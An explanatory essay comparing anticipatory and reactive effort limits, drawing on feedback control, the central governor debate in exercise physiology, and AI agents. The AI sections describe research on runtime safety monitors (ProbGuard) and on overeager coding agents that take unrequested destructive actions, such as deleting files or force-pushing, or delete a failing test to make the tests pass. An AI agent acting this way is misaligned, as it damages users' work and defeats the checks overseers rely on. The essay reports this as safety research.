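# Anticipatory self-limitation in AI agents and lessons from fatigue physiology

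## Limiting effort before harm and after it

Anticipatory self-limitation means reducing effort because harm is predicted, before any has occurred. A marathon runner does this by starting slowly on a hot day. A computer program would do it if it stopped searching for a better answer because long searches tend to turn up bad ones. Both examples raise the question of whether an agent, meaning any person, animal or machine that acts toward a goal, should ease off before anything has gone wrong. Exercise physiologists have argued for decades over whether the human body does this by itself, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have proposed several ways to build machines that would.

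An *anticipatory limit* is a rule that reduces effort based on a forecast of harm, before any harm is detected. A *reactive limit* is a rule that reduces or stops effort only after harm or a fault is detected. An athlete's effort is the power their muscles put out, while an AI agent's is the amount of searching, computing and acting that goes into a task. Either kind of limit can work through a *governor*, a mechanism inside a system or attached to it that holds its output below what it could produce.

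### Feedback and feedforward

Engineers make nearly the same distinction between feedback and feedforward control. In the centrifugal governor of a steam engine, the engine spins a pair of weighted balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine and lets the balls drop back. Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2008) gives this as an early engineering example of feedback, in which a device measures what a system is doing and corrects it. The original governor was reactive because it corrected the speed only after it had changed. A thermostat is also reactive, since it switches on the heating when the room falls below the chosen temperature.

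Feedforward control acts on the cause of a disturbance before the effect arrives. In *Buffering, feedback, feedforward*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) give the example of a thermostat with a second sensor outside the house. The heating can start when the weather turns cold, before the room cools. It can also start unnecessarily if someone indoors has just lit the oven. No sensor covers every disturbance, and Heylighen and Joslyn argue that a pure feedforward system's small errors accumulate until they destroy the system, unless feedback corrects them.

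Feedback has its own inherent weakness, which W. Ross Ashby described in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A mouse can run for its hole when a cat approaches, before it is harmed, but a thermostat on a heated water bath turns on the heater only after the water has begun to cool. It can't detect the cold flask that someone is about to put in. Because the thermostat gets information about disturbances only from the water's temperature, holding that temperature perfectly constant would cut off the information it needs to do so. Ashby concluded that regulation by error can never be complete. It works well enough when harm is gradual, because small errors then provide the information that prevents large ones. For example, an animal goes through many degrees of thirst before it dies, and drinking partway through still saves it.

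Engineers use feedback and feedforward control together. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of process-control course slides, gives the example of a boiler drum that holds so little water that a sudden demand for steam quickly upsets its level. A feedback controller measures the level and adjusts the water supply. A feedforward controller measures the flow of steam leaving the drum and adjusts the supply before the level changes, and feedback then corrects for errors in the model of the boiler. The slides also show that feedforward can't fully cancel a disturbance that takes effect at once if the correction takes minutes to begin working, because the controller would have to act minutes before the disturbance occurred. Engineers use an approximation instead.

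Even simple devices mix the two methods. Heaters and sensors lag, so a good thermostat turns the heater off slightly before the room reaches its target, as Åström and Murray point out.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent working at full effort on a ten-minute task does 2 units of harm a minute. Its surroundings can tolerate 10 units. An alarm sounds when harm reaches 8 units, but stopping the work takes 3 minutes.

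Under the reactive limit, harm reaches 8 units after four minutes and the alarm sounds. The agent works for three more minutes, adding 6 units, and stops at 14, well past the tolerance. An anticipatory limit that halves effort from the start also halves the harm, to 1 unit a minute, so the ten-minute task ends at exactly 10. But the agent does only half the work it would have done at full effort. If the tolerance was really 20, the reduction was unnecessary, because the agent could have worked at full effort throughout. The table counts work in minutes at full effort.

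| Rule | Work done | Final harm | If the tolerance is 10 | If the tolerance is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 20 | Over by 10 | Just within |
| Reactive limit | 7 | 14 | Over by 4 | Within; 3 minutes' work lost |
| Anticipatory limit | 5 | 10 | Just within | Within; 5 minutes' work lost |

The choice between the two limits depends on the detection delay, the reversibility of the harm and the accuracy of the forecast. Let *p* be the probability that the tolerance is 10 rather than 20, and let *C* be the loss from exceeding it, measured in minutes of work. Under either tolerance, the anticipatory limit gives up two minutes of work compared with the reactive limit but avoids an expected loss of *pC*, so it is the better rule when *pC* is greater than 2. If the agent can repair the damage in four minutes, slowing down in advance is worthwhile only when the lower tolerance is more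 likely than not. If the damage is permanent and equivalent to 200 minutes of work, a probability just above 1% is enough to justify slowing down.

The delay determines whether the agent overshoots. Under the reactive limit, final harm is the alarm level plus the rate of harm times the delay, here 8 + 2 × 3 = 14. With a one-minute delay, the agent would have stopped at 10 without a forecast. If the three-minute delay can't be shortened, a designer could lower the alarm to 4. The agent would then stop at 10 after five minutes, having done as much work as under the anticipatory limit. This requires a detector that can register harm at 4. It also requires an estimate of the rate and the delay, so setting a reactive limit well already involves a little forecasting. When harm comes all at once, there is no low level at which to set an alarm. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a person who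 sees a gun pointed at them and should move before feeling the bullet.

Researchers already consider reversibility when they judge AI agents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) grades agents' unrequested actions by whether undoing them is trivial, effortful or impossible. A change to local files counts as minor if version control, software that keeps earlier copies, can restore them. Deleting files without a backup counts as serious, and so does a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a software project. The grading is more lenient if the agent fully undid the action before finishing. A reactive limit works well for changes that are easy to restore, since detecting and repairing them leaves little lasting loss, but when files are deleted without a backup, detection comes too late to prevent the loss.

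The forecast can be too high or too low. If harm actually grows at 3 units a minute at full effort, the agent that halved its effort would finish with 15 units of harm despite appearing cautious. Adding the alarm would stop it at 12.5 units, while an agent working at full effort with the same alarm would reach 17. Slower work adds less harm during the alarm's delay, which is a reason to combine the two limits even when the forecast is poor.

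*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in AI agents. Its example is a household robot that puts water on to boil and then leaves to fetch a parcel, under a rule that it must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. A reactive monitor reports nothing until the robot has broken the rule or is about to. ProbGuard learns from recorded runs how often an agent moves from one situation to another. In the stove example, agents in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions (16.85%). The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that a run will never reach a state that experts have marked as unsafe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

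In driving simulations, the monitor gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning of collisions and traffic violations at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds. With household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behavior by 65.37%, and agents still completed 80.4% of the tasks they completed without a monitor. A stricter setting that halted the agent cut unsafe behavior by 93.60%, but agents completed fewer tasks. Some of the lost tasks may have been achievable only by unsafe means, so the losses may overstate how many tasks were lost to mistaken forecasts. The method depends on experts who can name the unsafe states beforehand.

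### When an AI agent's harm sets off no alarm

The designers of an AI agent have a *true objective*, the thing they want, but they usually give the agent a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, to maximize. For example, someone who wants a working program may ask for one that passes a set of tests. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a system searches for high scores on its proxy, or how strongly training pushes it toward them. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective under strong optimization pressure. An agent that searches modestly for a way to pass the tests will probably find a repair to the program, but one that searches harder may discover that deleting the failing test also works. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* lists such a deletion as a destructive shortcut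 in its grading scheme.

In the worked example, the alarm measured the harm itself. Under Goodhart's law, the proxy may be the only measure available, and it keeps improving while results on the true objective get worse. The detection delay then lasts until a person looks, which is a strong argument for limiting the search in advance. But the same lack of measurement makes it just as hard to forecast where the search should stop, because designers who cannot measure the true objective have little to learn from. Proposals for mild optimization, which are designs that pursue a goal without seeking the highest attainable score, have to deal with both problems.

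A *side effect* is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings that the task did not call for. It can do harm even when the proxy and the true objective agree about the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies one kind, the *overeager action*, which is an action outside the scope the user authorized, taken during a harmless task that the agent could have completed within that scope. For instance, an agent asked to tidy a folder may delete files that the user meant to keep. Users seldom list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. Stating the limits in the request would make the test easier, but it would then measure a different ability, because the agent would only have to compare its actions with the text. A reactive rule that checks for forbidden actions has the same problem, because most of them are not written down. Impact regularization is meant to work without such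 a list, by subtracting from an agent's reward a penalty for how much it changes its surroundings or options.

### Why exercise physiology is a fair place to look

The human body can damage itself through overexertion, and physiologists have tested whether it limits effort before that damage occurs. They can vary the heat, the distance and what an athlete knows about the task, then record when effort falls.

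*Homeostasis* is the maintenance of a steady internal state. *Biological Prescience* describes the classical account, in which this process begins only after an error has occurred. Researchers increasingly distinguish this "reactive homeostasis" from a "predictive" kind, and *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* reports little disagreement that the brain produces anticipatory behavior. The open question is whether the brain also restrains effort during hard exercise, and whether it does so to prevent injury.

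Mauger (2013), in *Fatigue is a pain*, uses *fatigue* to mean any exercise-induced reduction in the ability to exert muscle force or power, whether or not the person can keep going. A *motor unit* is one nerve cell and the muscle fibers it controls. A signal from the nerve cell makes all of those fibers contract at once (*Magnetomyographic evaluation of motor unit size*). The nervous system raises force partly by *recruitment*, which means bringing more motor units into use.

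Researchers track the recruitment of motor units through *electromyography* (EMG), a recording of the electrical activity of muscle, often from electrodes on the skin. Skin electrodes pick up many overlapping signals, and according to *Analysis and Biophysics of Surface EMG for Physiotherapists and Kinesiologists*, neighboring muscles, fat under the skin and the equipment all affect the result. A falling signal therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the nervous system is using fewer motor units.

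*Core temperature*, the temperature of the deep organs, shows how near an athlete is to dangerous overheating. *Perceived exertion* is how hard the exercise feels. The usual measure is Borg's scale, which *The effects of motivational verbal phrases on isoinertial force production* describes as running from 6 (no exertion at all) to 20 (maximal exertion).

*Pacing* is the distribution of effort over a task. *Performance Kinetics During Repeated Sprints is Influenced by Knowledge of Task Endpoint* describes pacing as a combination of feedforward, in which athletes choose an intensity before they start based on the expected duration and their past experience, and feedback, in which they adjust that intensity to signals from the working muscles. Pacing can only appear where people are free to slow down, but many laboratory tests hold the workload fixed until the subject gives up. Mauger objects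 that such tests reveal what causes failure, which an athlete who races well never reaches.

Marathon runners set their starting pace partly by the weather and the expected difficulty of the course, and they can speed up near the finish. According to *The central governor model of exercise regulation applied to the marathon* (2007), if fatigue came only from chemical changes in the muscles, exercise should instead end only after some bodily system has failed, with every available motor unit in the active muscles already in use. The paper attributes the runners' pacing to a central governor, a hypothesized process by which the brain restricts muscle use so that exercise never causes bodily failure. *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little* objects that incentives alone seem able to override it. A cautious start shows anticipation, but that anticipation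 could come from a protective mechanism or from the runner's memory of an earlier hot race.

A finer test is whether athletes respond to how fast strain builds up. *Rate dependent influence of arterial desaturation on self-selected exercise intensity during cycling* argues that a feedforward system can distinguish the body's present state from how fast that state is changing. If two cyclists have equally low blood oxygen and the one whose oxygen is dropping faster eases off more, that would support feedforward control, but only modestly, since ordinary feedback controllers can also respond to rates of change. The evidence would be stronger if power and EMG fell while core temperature was still safe in athletes who knew that a long, hot stretch lay ahead, but not in equally warm athletes who expected to stop soon.

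## The view that the brain slows the body in advance

In the late nineteenth century, the Italian physiologist Angelo Mosso called fatigue one of the body's "most marvelous perfections". He believed that tiredness grows faster than the work done and so saves people from injury. *Fatigue is a brain-derived emotion that regulates the exercise behavior* (Noakes, 2012) presents Mosso as a forerunner of the central governor model, which Noakes and his colleagues developed at the University of Cape Town. For most of the century between the two men, physiologists looked for the cause of fatigue in the heart and the muscles.

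### Hill's governor for the heart

A. V. Hill, a British muscle physiologist and Nobel laureate, studied exercise with colleagues at University College London between 1923 and 1925. He also ran laps of an 84.5-meter track at 10, 12 and 16 km/h, and concluded that at the fastest speed his muscles did not get enough oxygen and built up lactic acid, which tired him. This is an example of *peripheral fatigue*, a loss of force that arises in the muscle itself.

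In Hill's model, the muscles run short of oxygen because the heart can't pump them enough blood, and the heart can't pump more because its own muscle is also short of oxygen. A heart in that state would damage itself if it kept working as hard. Hill, Long and Lupton therefore suggested in 1924 that some mechanism in the heart or the nervous system, which they compared to a governor, slows the circulation when the blood becomes seriously short of oxygen. In the same passage, quoted in *Evidence that a central governor regulates exercise performance* (Noakes, Peltonen and Rusko, 2001), they admitted that they had no direct evidence. Their indirect evidence came from athletes who breathed oxygen-rich gas. The athletes' oxygen intake often rose by more than the higher oxygen content of their blood could explain, so the heart was presumably pumping more blood as well, as it would if a restraint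 had been lifted.

Hill's governor was reactive, like the governor of a steam engine. It responded to a shortage that already existed, regardless of how far the athlete still had to run.

The governor dropped out of textbooks some time after the Second World War. Noakes suspects this was because exercise tests with heart monitoring showed that a healthy heart gets enough blood even at maximal effort. Physiologists kept the rest of Hill's model, in which the heart's output limits exercise, but Noakes objects that without the governor they had lost Hill's explanation of why the output stops rising. Removing the sac around a dog's heart raises its maximal output, which suggests another explanation, that the heart can fill only so far. Noakes, Peltonen and Rusko reply that this result may not apply to upright humans, because most of a running dog's blood is level with its heart, which makes filling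 easier.

### Ulmer's teleoanticipation

Nerve signals to the muscles control how they move and how hard they work, and therefore how fast the body uses energy. Ulmer (1996), in *Concept of an extracellular regulation of muscular metabolic rate during heavy exercise*, argued that an athlete in competition can only get this rate right if the control system includes a "programmer" that takes the finishing point into account. He called this *teleoanticipation*, or setting effort by working backward from the expected end of the task. He supported the idea with experiments using Borg's scale of perceived exertion and suggested that migrating birds need similar control, both individually and as a flock.

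In its simplest form, the calculation divides the strain the athlete can still safely take on by the time left. Suppose a runner can take on 600 units of strain before coming to harm. A ten-minute race allows 60 units a minute, while an hour-long race allows 10. If the runner has used 360 units halfway through the hour, the remaining 240 allow only 8 a minute, so the runner should slow down even though nothing is wrong yet. Two runners in the same physical condition should also work at different rates if one has farther to go, whereas Hill's governor would set the same limit for both.

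*The Problem of Effort Distribution in Heavy Glycolytic Trials* (Cicchella, 2022) describes the central governor as the proposed physical counterpart of teleoanticipation. This review of short, intense efforts found it still unclear whether such a governor exists.

### From protecting the heart to protecting the whole body

Noakes rediscovered Hill's governor in the late 1990s while preparing a reply to critics. He had no idea then what the governor could be, UCT News reported in *UCT brainiacs hope to turn exercise science on its head* (2004).

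Noakes, Peltonen and Rusko first looked for evidence in people exercising with too little oxygen, when the heart is most at risk. If the heart simply supplies the muscles, it should pump as hard as it can to make up for the shortage, but if a governor protects the heart, its maximal output should fall. They found only two studies that had measured such a fall during a short-term oxygen shortage, and the prevailing view was that maximal output stays the same. Electrocardiograms showed no sign that the heart was short of blood.

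The fall in the heart's output is weak evidence by itself, because the heart also pumps less when the legs do less work. Noakes, Peltonen and Rusko accept that this may explain the fall, so their argument depends more on what happens in the muscles. Kayser and colleagues had found that the muscles' electrical activity at peak effort was reduced at altitude and rose when people breathed extra oxygen, which suggests that the nervous system had been limiting how much muscle was used. In the 2001 version of the model, the governor reduces the amount of muscle in use so that an oxygen shortage never develops in the heart or the brain, whereas Hill's governor slowed the heart once a shortage was present.

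In *From catastrophe to complexity* (2004), Noakes, St Clair Gibson and Lambert argued that this protection covers every system in the body. Their argument begins with adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that powers muscle contraction. A kilogram of muscle holds 5 to 7 millimoles of ATP and can use about 3 millimoles a second. If production fell a fifth short of demand at that rate, the ATP would run out in 8 to 12 seconds and the muscle would lock in rigor, the stiffness seen after death. Nobody has described rigor during exercise in any vertebrate, so something must end exercise before the ATP runs out.

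Whatever keeps muscles from running out of ATP need not be the brain. Chemical changes inside a muscle could weaken its contractions before the ATP is gone. Noakes, Peltonen and Rusko themselves wrote of "peripheral governors" in the heart and skeletal muscles, which quickly lose force when their blood supply is inadequate. The absence of rigor shows that the body matches its use of ATP to its supply very closely, but it doesn't show where the control lies.

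### From the starting pace to the feeling of fatigue

According to Noakes, the brain begins by recruiting a certain number of motor units. The number depends on how long the athlete expects to exercise, past experience, motivation, sleep, mental tiredness and the presence of rivals. The athlete therefore starts at an intensity that the brain estimates the body can sustain for the whole task. When athletes don't know how long the task will last, they pace themselves conservatively and speed up only once they are certain how close the finish is.

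Throughout the exercise, nerve signals from muscles and organs, called *afferent feedback*, reach the brain and spinal cord. In Noakes's account, these signals probably reflect blood oxygen, the muscles' carbohydrate stores, fluid loss and how fast heat builds up. The athlete also has conscious information, such as the distance covered. Noakes and colleagues propose that the brain unconsciously combines the body's current rate of energy use with the planned end point and memories of earlier exercise.

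The brain responds by recruiting more or fewer motor units. Because the feedback takes time to act, Noakes and colleagues expect an athlete's power to oscillate continuously. They also argue that a single bout of exercise can reset the system, changing how the body uses energy and how tired the athlete feels in the next bout.

The athlete is aware of only one part of this process, the feeling of fatigue. Noakes and colleagues think the brain generates this feeling as an interpretation of what the current effort will do to the athlete's future capacity. They contrast this with catastrophe models, their name for theories in which athletes tire only after pushing some bodily system past its capacity. In those models, the feeling would come directly from changes in the muscles. Fatigue is unpleasant, which deters the athlete from working harder. This is why Noakes classes it as an emotion.

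By 2012, Noakes had gone further and called these sensations "illusionary" because he thought they were largely independent of the athlete's real biological state. Applying the idea to close finishes, he argued that perhaps as many as 65% of the muscle fibers in both leaders' legs are inactive near the end of a race, so the runner in second place could surely have used a few more. He hypothesized that the runner-up has at some point accepted second place, though he described this as unproven.

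This is hard to reconcile with the protective purpose of the model, because a sensation that had little to do with the state of the body would protect it poorly. In Ross Tucker's version of the model, the sensation remains connected to the state of the body.

### Tucker's template for perceived exertion

Tucker (2009), in *The anticipatory regulation of performance*, proposed that perceived exertion links the body's signals to changes in pace. In this model, the brain uses the expected duration to set the initial work rate and to form a "template" of how fast perceived exertion should rise. The body's signals produce the exertion the athlete actually feels. If this exertion is above the template, the athlete reduces power, and if it is below, the athlete can increase power.

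Noakes reports that perceived exertion rises in a straight line with the fraction of the task completed and reaches its maximum at the end of any all-out effort. A template with these properties can be written as

*expected exertion = starting exertion + (20 − starting exertion) × fraction of the task completed*

where 20 is the top of Borg's scale. Suppose a runner starts an hour-long race at 12. The template value after 30 minutes is 16. If the runner already feels 18, exertion has been rising by 0.2 points a minute and will reach 20 after 40 minutes, with a third of the race still to go. The runner should slow down, although 18 would be a perfectly good rating ten minutes from the end. In a two-hour race with the same start, the template value after 30 minutes is only 14, so even a rating of 16 would be a reason to ease off.

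The limit in this version is anticipatory because it depends on where the rating is heading. In a talk he summarized in *Ross speaks* (2009), Tucker gave the example of athletes who slow down in the middle of a race, when they are not hot, yet speed up at the end, when their body temperature may be close to its limit. He suspected that the control is partly conscious and partly unconscious, because people choose to slow down but also slow involuntarily without feeling that the effort has risen.

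Noakes infers from the straight line that the brain must set the template before exercise begins or shortly afterward. But athletes who know the distance left and keep adjusting their pace to it could also produce that line without a stored template.

In an experiment Noakes describes, Swart and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the physical sensations of exercise from the effort of keeping going. Their subjects cycled 100 km twice, once at maximal effort and once at a lower effort, with several all-out 1 km sprints in each ride. They rated only their physical sensations on Borg's scale, and rated their sense of effort on a new scale, the task effort and awareness scale. Physical sensations rose gradually and peaked at 19 only in the final sprint of each ride, while the sense of effort was maximal at the end of every sprint.

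Noakes concludes that the sense of effort stays low as long as physical sensations follow the template. If the pace pushes them above it, the sense of effort rises and the athlete chooses to slow down. The result for physical sensations supports this better than the result for effort, because the researchers had told the subjects to sprint as hard as they could, and those instructions would produce a maximal effort score anyway.

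### What the model predicts

The central governor model and a catastrophe model lead to different expectations about how people exercise.

| Observation | Catastrophe model | Central governor model |
|---|---|---|
| Motor units in use at exhaustion | All that are available | Only some |
| Capacity left at exhaustion | None until the athlete has rested | A reserve |
| Pace in the first minutes | No adjustment for the distance ahead | Slower when the expected distance is longer |
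| Pace near the finish | Falling as fatigue builds | Often faster |
| State of the body at the end | At least one system has failed | All systems still within safe limits |

Noakes considers muscle recruitment the most compelling evidence. He reports that people use only 35 to 50% of the active muscle mass in prolonged exercise and about 60% in maximal exercise. If fatigue arose only in the muscles, the brain should compensate by recruiting fresh motor units until none were left. Noakes and colleagues add that nobody has proposed how chemicals in tired muscle could directly stop the brain from recruiting resting units.

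If the percentages are right, the nervous system must be leaving muscle unused. Noakes and colleagues allow that this restraint could come from higher brain regions or from a reflex in which chemical sensors in the muscle inhibit the command to contract. Such a reflex would respond to changes that had already happened. Incomplete recruitment is therefore evidence of a governor in the broad sense, but it can't establish that the governor is anticipatory.

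The starting pace is better evidence of anticipation. Athletes start a short event faster than a long one, before their muscles could have sent back any information about fatigue, and muscles probably can't detect how far the athlete intends to run. Athletes also tend to run harder in competition than in training, which Noakes takes as a sign that motivation affects the pace the brain sets. But a deliberate choice of pace would explain both facts equally well.

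Athletes often speed up over about the last 10% of an event, which is called the *end spurt*. Those who do must have had capacity in reserve, however exhausted they felt. If fatigue grew steadily until the muscles could do no more, they would be slowest just before the finish. Noakes points out that if fatigue means the muscles can't keep up the desired force, these athletes were not fatigued.

Ulmer's calculation explains why the reserve becomes available so late. A runner who keeps 60 units of strain in reserve for surprises can safely use very little of it with half an hour to go. With two minutes left, few surprises remain, so the runner can use the 60 units by adding 30 a minute. The end spurt is therefore strong evidence against the idea that failing muscles alone set the pace. It is weaker evidence for an unconscious protective system, because a runner who had consciously saved energy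 for the finish would also speed up.

Noakes's other main argument is that healthy athletes rarely collapse. If only organ failure could stop highly motivated competitors, their organs would fail often. *The central governor model of exercise regulation applied to the marathon* points out that runners normally finish a marathon without such failure. Noakes adds that a body that simply ran until it failed would have no use for unpleasant symptoms of fatigue. Motivation would also make no difference, because it cannot force a failed muscle to work.

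These observations make a pure catastrophe model implausible. But any effective limit would make collapse rare, including a reactive one that stopped athletes at the first sign of trouble, or ordinary discomfort that made them want to stop. Physiologists who reject the central governor explain the same facts with motivation and conscious effort. Trials in the heat or with false information about distance test more directly whether the brain slows the body in advance.

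### From a governor to a network

The proposed governor has become harder to locate as the model has developed. In 2001, Noakes, Peltonen and Rusko thought its oxygen sensor might lie in the blood vessels of the heart or in the brain. In *Evidence for complex system integration and dynamic neural regulation* (2004), St Clair Gibson and Noakes described a "governor" region of the brain but placed it within a complex system whose parts interact before, during and after exercise. In *Time to move beyond a brainless exercise physiology* (2011), Noakes attributed the regulation to "complex systems" in the central nervous system.

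In 2012, Noakes reviewed evidence on many brain areas, including the insular cortex, which helps evaluate threats to the body's internal state. Hilty and colleagues found that part of the insular cortex became active just before people gave up a tiring handgrip, and that its communication with the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, increased during tiring cycling. Tanaka and Watanabe proposed that physical fatigue depends on the balance between a network that inhibits the motor cortex and one that stimulates it, and that motivation strengthens the second. St Clair Gibson, Swart and Tucker later questioned the division between "central" and "peripheral" control. In their "integrative governor" theory, set out in *The interaction of psychological and physiological homeostatic drives*, psychological and physiological drives act together.

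A distributed process is more plausible than a single control center because many parts of the brain are active during exercise. It is also harder to test, since researchers can't look for one region whose damage would remove the limit. Activity in the insular cortex before someone lets go of a handgrip could mean that the brain is restraining the muscles or only that it is registering discomfort.

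Noakes also accepts that potentially "everything" can affect athletic performance, so a change in performance after a drug, a prize or a piece of music does little to test the model. The testable claim is about safety. The model would be wrong if healthy athletes regularly slowed down only after an organ had begun to fail.

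## Accounts of fatigue that need no governor

Critics of the central governor model offer three main alternatives. The oldest is that exercise ends because the muscles can no longer do the work, often for lack of oxygen. Weir and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the cause of fatigue depends on the kind of exercise. Samuele Marcora, an exercise physiologist, thinks people stop because the effort becomes greater than they are willing to make.

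### How muscles lose force

Every voluntary muscle contraction depends on a series of steps. Cells in the brain's motor cortex excite nerve cells in the spinal cord, which excite the muscle fibers. An electrical signal then spreads along each fiber and triggers the release of calcium from a store inside it. The calcium allows two sets of protein filaments, actin and myosin, to grip and pull past each other, powered by ATP. Exercise can impair any of these steps, as *Mind over muscle?* (Staiano, 2013) explains using a list that Bigland-Ritchie drew up in 1981.

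Peripheral fatigue occurs inside the muscle. During hard exercise, the fibers rebuild ATP by breaking down a small fuel reserve called phosphocreatine, and this releases phosphate. The phosphate weakens the pull of the filaments and makes them less sensitive to calcium. It can also enter the calcium store and bind to the calcium there, so each nerve signal releases less. Potassium leaks out of the fibers, which makes them harder to excite. Acid also builds up, though it probably matters less than physiologists once thought. Together, these changes reduce the force produced by the same nerve signal.

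Exercise ends when the most power a person can produce falls below what the task requires. Suppose a cyclist's maximal power starts at 600 watts and falls by 30 watts a minute. Riding at 300 watts becomes impossible after ten minutes, and riding at 450 watts after five. Many physiologists add *central fatigue*, in which the nervous system becomes less able to drive the muscles fully. With or without central fatigue, the cyclist stops because continuing is impossible, so the explanation doesn't require any prediction of harm.

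### Oxygen supply as the limit

Muscle fibers that run short of oxygen rely more on reactions that produce phosphate and acid. As people work harder, their oxygen uptake rises until it levels off at their *maximal oxygen uptake*.

Shephard, in *Is it Time to Retire the ‘Central Governor’?* (2009), traces this plateau to the heart. As oxygen travels from the air to the muscles, its concentration drops most between the small blood vessels of the lungs and those of the muscles, which makes blood flow the main bottleneck. The vessels in the muscles could accept more blood than the heart sends them. Blood transfusions and oxygen-rich air both raise maximal oxygen uptake, as expected if supply is the limit. For a governor to explain this increase, it would have to sense the extra oxygen and then let more muscle work.

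Noakes has argued that the plateau is too rare to support this view. He and St Clair Gibson reviewed studies from around the world and found a plateau in about half of the people tested. Shephard replies that a plateau in even half of people is hard to reconcile with a governor, and that poor methods explain many of the cases where none was found. For example, one study found a plateau in only 12 of 71 people, but it used a cycle ergometer (a stationary bicycle that measures power) and raised the load continuously from zero. Shephard recommends starting close to the person's maximum.

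Shephard's reply would be circular if researchers dismissed every test without a plateau as a bad test. He partly answers this objection with his own work with elderly people, in which ratings of motivation made before and during the test identified the few who failed to reach a plateau.

*Maximal oxygen uptake is not limited by a central nervous system governor* (Brink-Elfegoun, Kaijser and colleagues, 2007) tested the governor more directly. Eight well-trained men exercised their arms and legs together until exhaustion at two work rates, one 10% higher than the other. They lasted an average of 4 minutes 50 seconds at the lower rate and 3 minutes 40 seconds at the higher. If a governor set maximal oxygen uptake by capping the heart's work, the heart should have reached the same cap at both rates.

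Oxygen uptake differed by only 0.02 liters a minute between the two work rates. The men's hearts also beat at about the same rate and pumped about the same amount of blood. But systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each beat, was 19 mmHg higher at the higher work rate. A heart that pumps the same amount against a higher pressure does more work, so their hearts had not reached a protective cap at the lower rate, even though oxygen uptake was already at its maximum.

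*Limitations of maximal oxygen uptake during whole-body exercise* (Brink-Elfegoun, 2007) discusses this study alongside a companion study, in which the muscles' electrical activity also rose with the work rate while oxygen uptake stayed level. The brain was apparently using more muscle without any gain in oxygen. Brink-Elfegoun concludes that the limit is how much blood the heart can pump, and that neither the heart's mechanical work nor its energy supply sets this limit.

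These results are strong evidence against a governor that limits maximal oxygen uptake to protect the heart. They are weaker evidence about why the men stopped, because a ceiling on oxygen uptake doesn't determine how long someone will keep working at that ceiling.

Noakes and Marino (2008), in *Does a central governor regulate maximal exercise*, drew the opposite conclusion from the companion study, calling its data "definitive evidence for the action of a central governor". In a later debate they argued that maximal oxygen uptake depends on how much muscle the brain will use. Hopkins (2009), in *The Improbable Central Governor of Maximal Endurance Performance*, objects that people use more muscle in a shorter, harder bout. If so, their oxygen uptake should have been higher in that bout, but it was not. Noakes could answer that the governor reduces muscle use as the bout goes on, but Hopkins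 doubts that power could then stay constant. Björn Ekblom, who worked on both studies, added that a governor meant to protect the heart would surely act on the heart directly.

### Fatigue that protects the muscle

Noakes's case against peripheral fatigue relies heavily on the failings of the lactic acid theory. Weir and colleagues objected that other changes in the muscle also reduce force, so refuting that theory does not refute peripheral fatigue. They also suggested that the loss of force may itself protect the muscle. A fiber that releases less calcium contracts less strongly and uses less ATP, which would explain why muscles don't go into rigor during exercise.

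Hopkins describes similar loops in other organs. If the heart tires, it pumps less blood, the muscles lose power and need less blood, and the load on the heart falls. If fluid starts to collect in the lungs, less oxygen reaches the blood, the muscles slow down, and the pressure that was forcing fluid into the lungs drops. These limits are reactive, because each begins with a change that has already happened, but they act early enough to prevent a catastrophe without a forecast or a central controller.

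Researchers can check this idea with electrical stimulation, which can drive a muscle harder than voluntary effort can. If only restraint by the brain kept muscles from going into rigor, strong stimulation should cause it. Hopkins and Shephard both cite an experiment by Spriet and colleagues in which stimulated muscles became fatigued but did not go into rigor.

The brain has no such loop. Overheating or a lack of oxygen can disrupt the brain, and the only automatic response that reduces the demand is fainting, which would be disastrous for an animal running from a predator. Hopkins therefore thinks the brain depends on unpleasant feelings of heat and breathlessness to make people slow down. He calls this "a governor of sorts", but one that lets people push their bodies to the maximum until the feelings become intolerable.

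Weir and colleagues propose more broadly that the mechanism of fatigue varies with the exercise, a view they call *task dependency*. Evidence for this comes from experiments in which people hold a contraction for as long as they can. Staiano reports that people who held 20% of their maximal force could still produce well over that amount when they gave up. At 80% of maximal force, the muscles themselves seemed to fail.

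Kayser and colleagues saw signs of restraint by the nervous system only after their subjects had spent a month at 5,050 meters. At sea level, the muscles' electrical activity rose as subjects neared exhaustion and their blood became much more acidic, which the researchers took as signs of a limit in the muscles. Shephard cautions that breathlessness, weight loss and dehydration could also have affected the result at altitude.

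In longer events, the limit may be heat or the muscles' store of glycogen, a carbohydrate fuel. Task dependency fits all these findings, but a theory that lets the cause vary freely would fit almost any result. Task dependency becomes testable when it specifies the cause for a given task, for example by predicting that people will have a large reserve of force when they give up on a light contraction and very little when they give up on a heavy one.

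### Deciding to stop

Marcora's *psychobiological model* treats exercise as voluntary behavior. It uses the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of motivation, in which people put more effort into a task as it gets harder, up to a limit called *potential motivation*, the most effort they are willing to make. They give up when the task demands more than that or when success seems impossible.

A cyclist riding at fixed power can only continue or stop, but people in a race can also change pace. Staiano lists five things that influence their pace: how hard the exercise feels, potential motivation, the total distance, the distance left, and memories of how past exercise felt. A runner can start a long race slowly because a faster start felt terrible last time. Near the finish, the same runner can accept an effort that would have been too much an hour earlier. This explains the cautious start and the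 end spurt without assuming any unconscious calculation. The runner is still looking ahead, but is predicting how the effort will feel rather than whether it will cause injury.

Marcora and Staiano think the sense of effort comes mainly from the brain's command to the muscles. When motor areas send a command, they may also send a copy to areas that produce sensations. McCloskey and colleagues tested this by vibrating the tendons of people holding a steady force with the biceps. Vibrating the biceps tendon sets off a reflex that helps the muscle contract, so the brain can send a weaker command, and people reported less effort. Vibrating the triceps tendon had the opposite effect.

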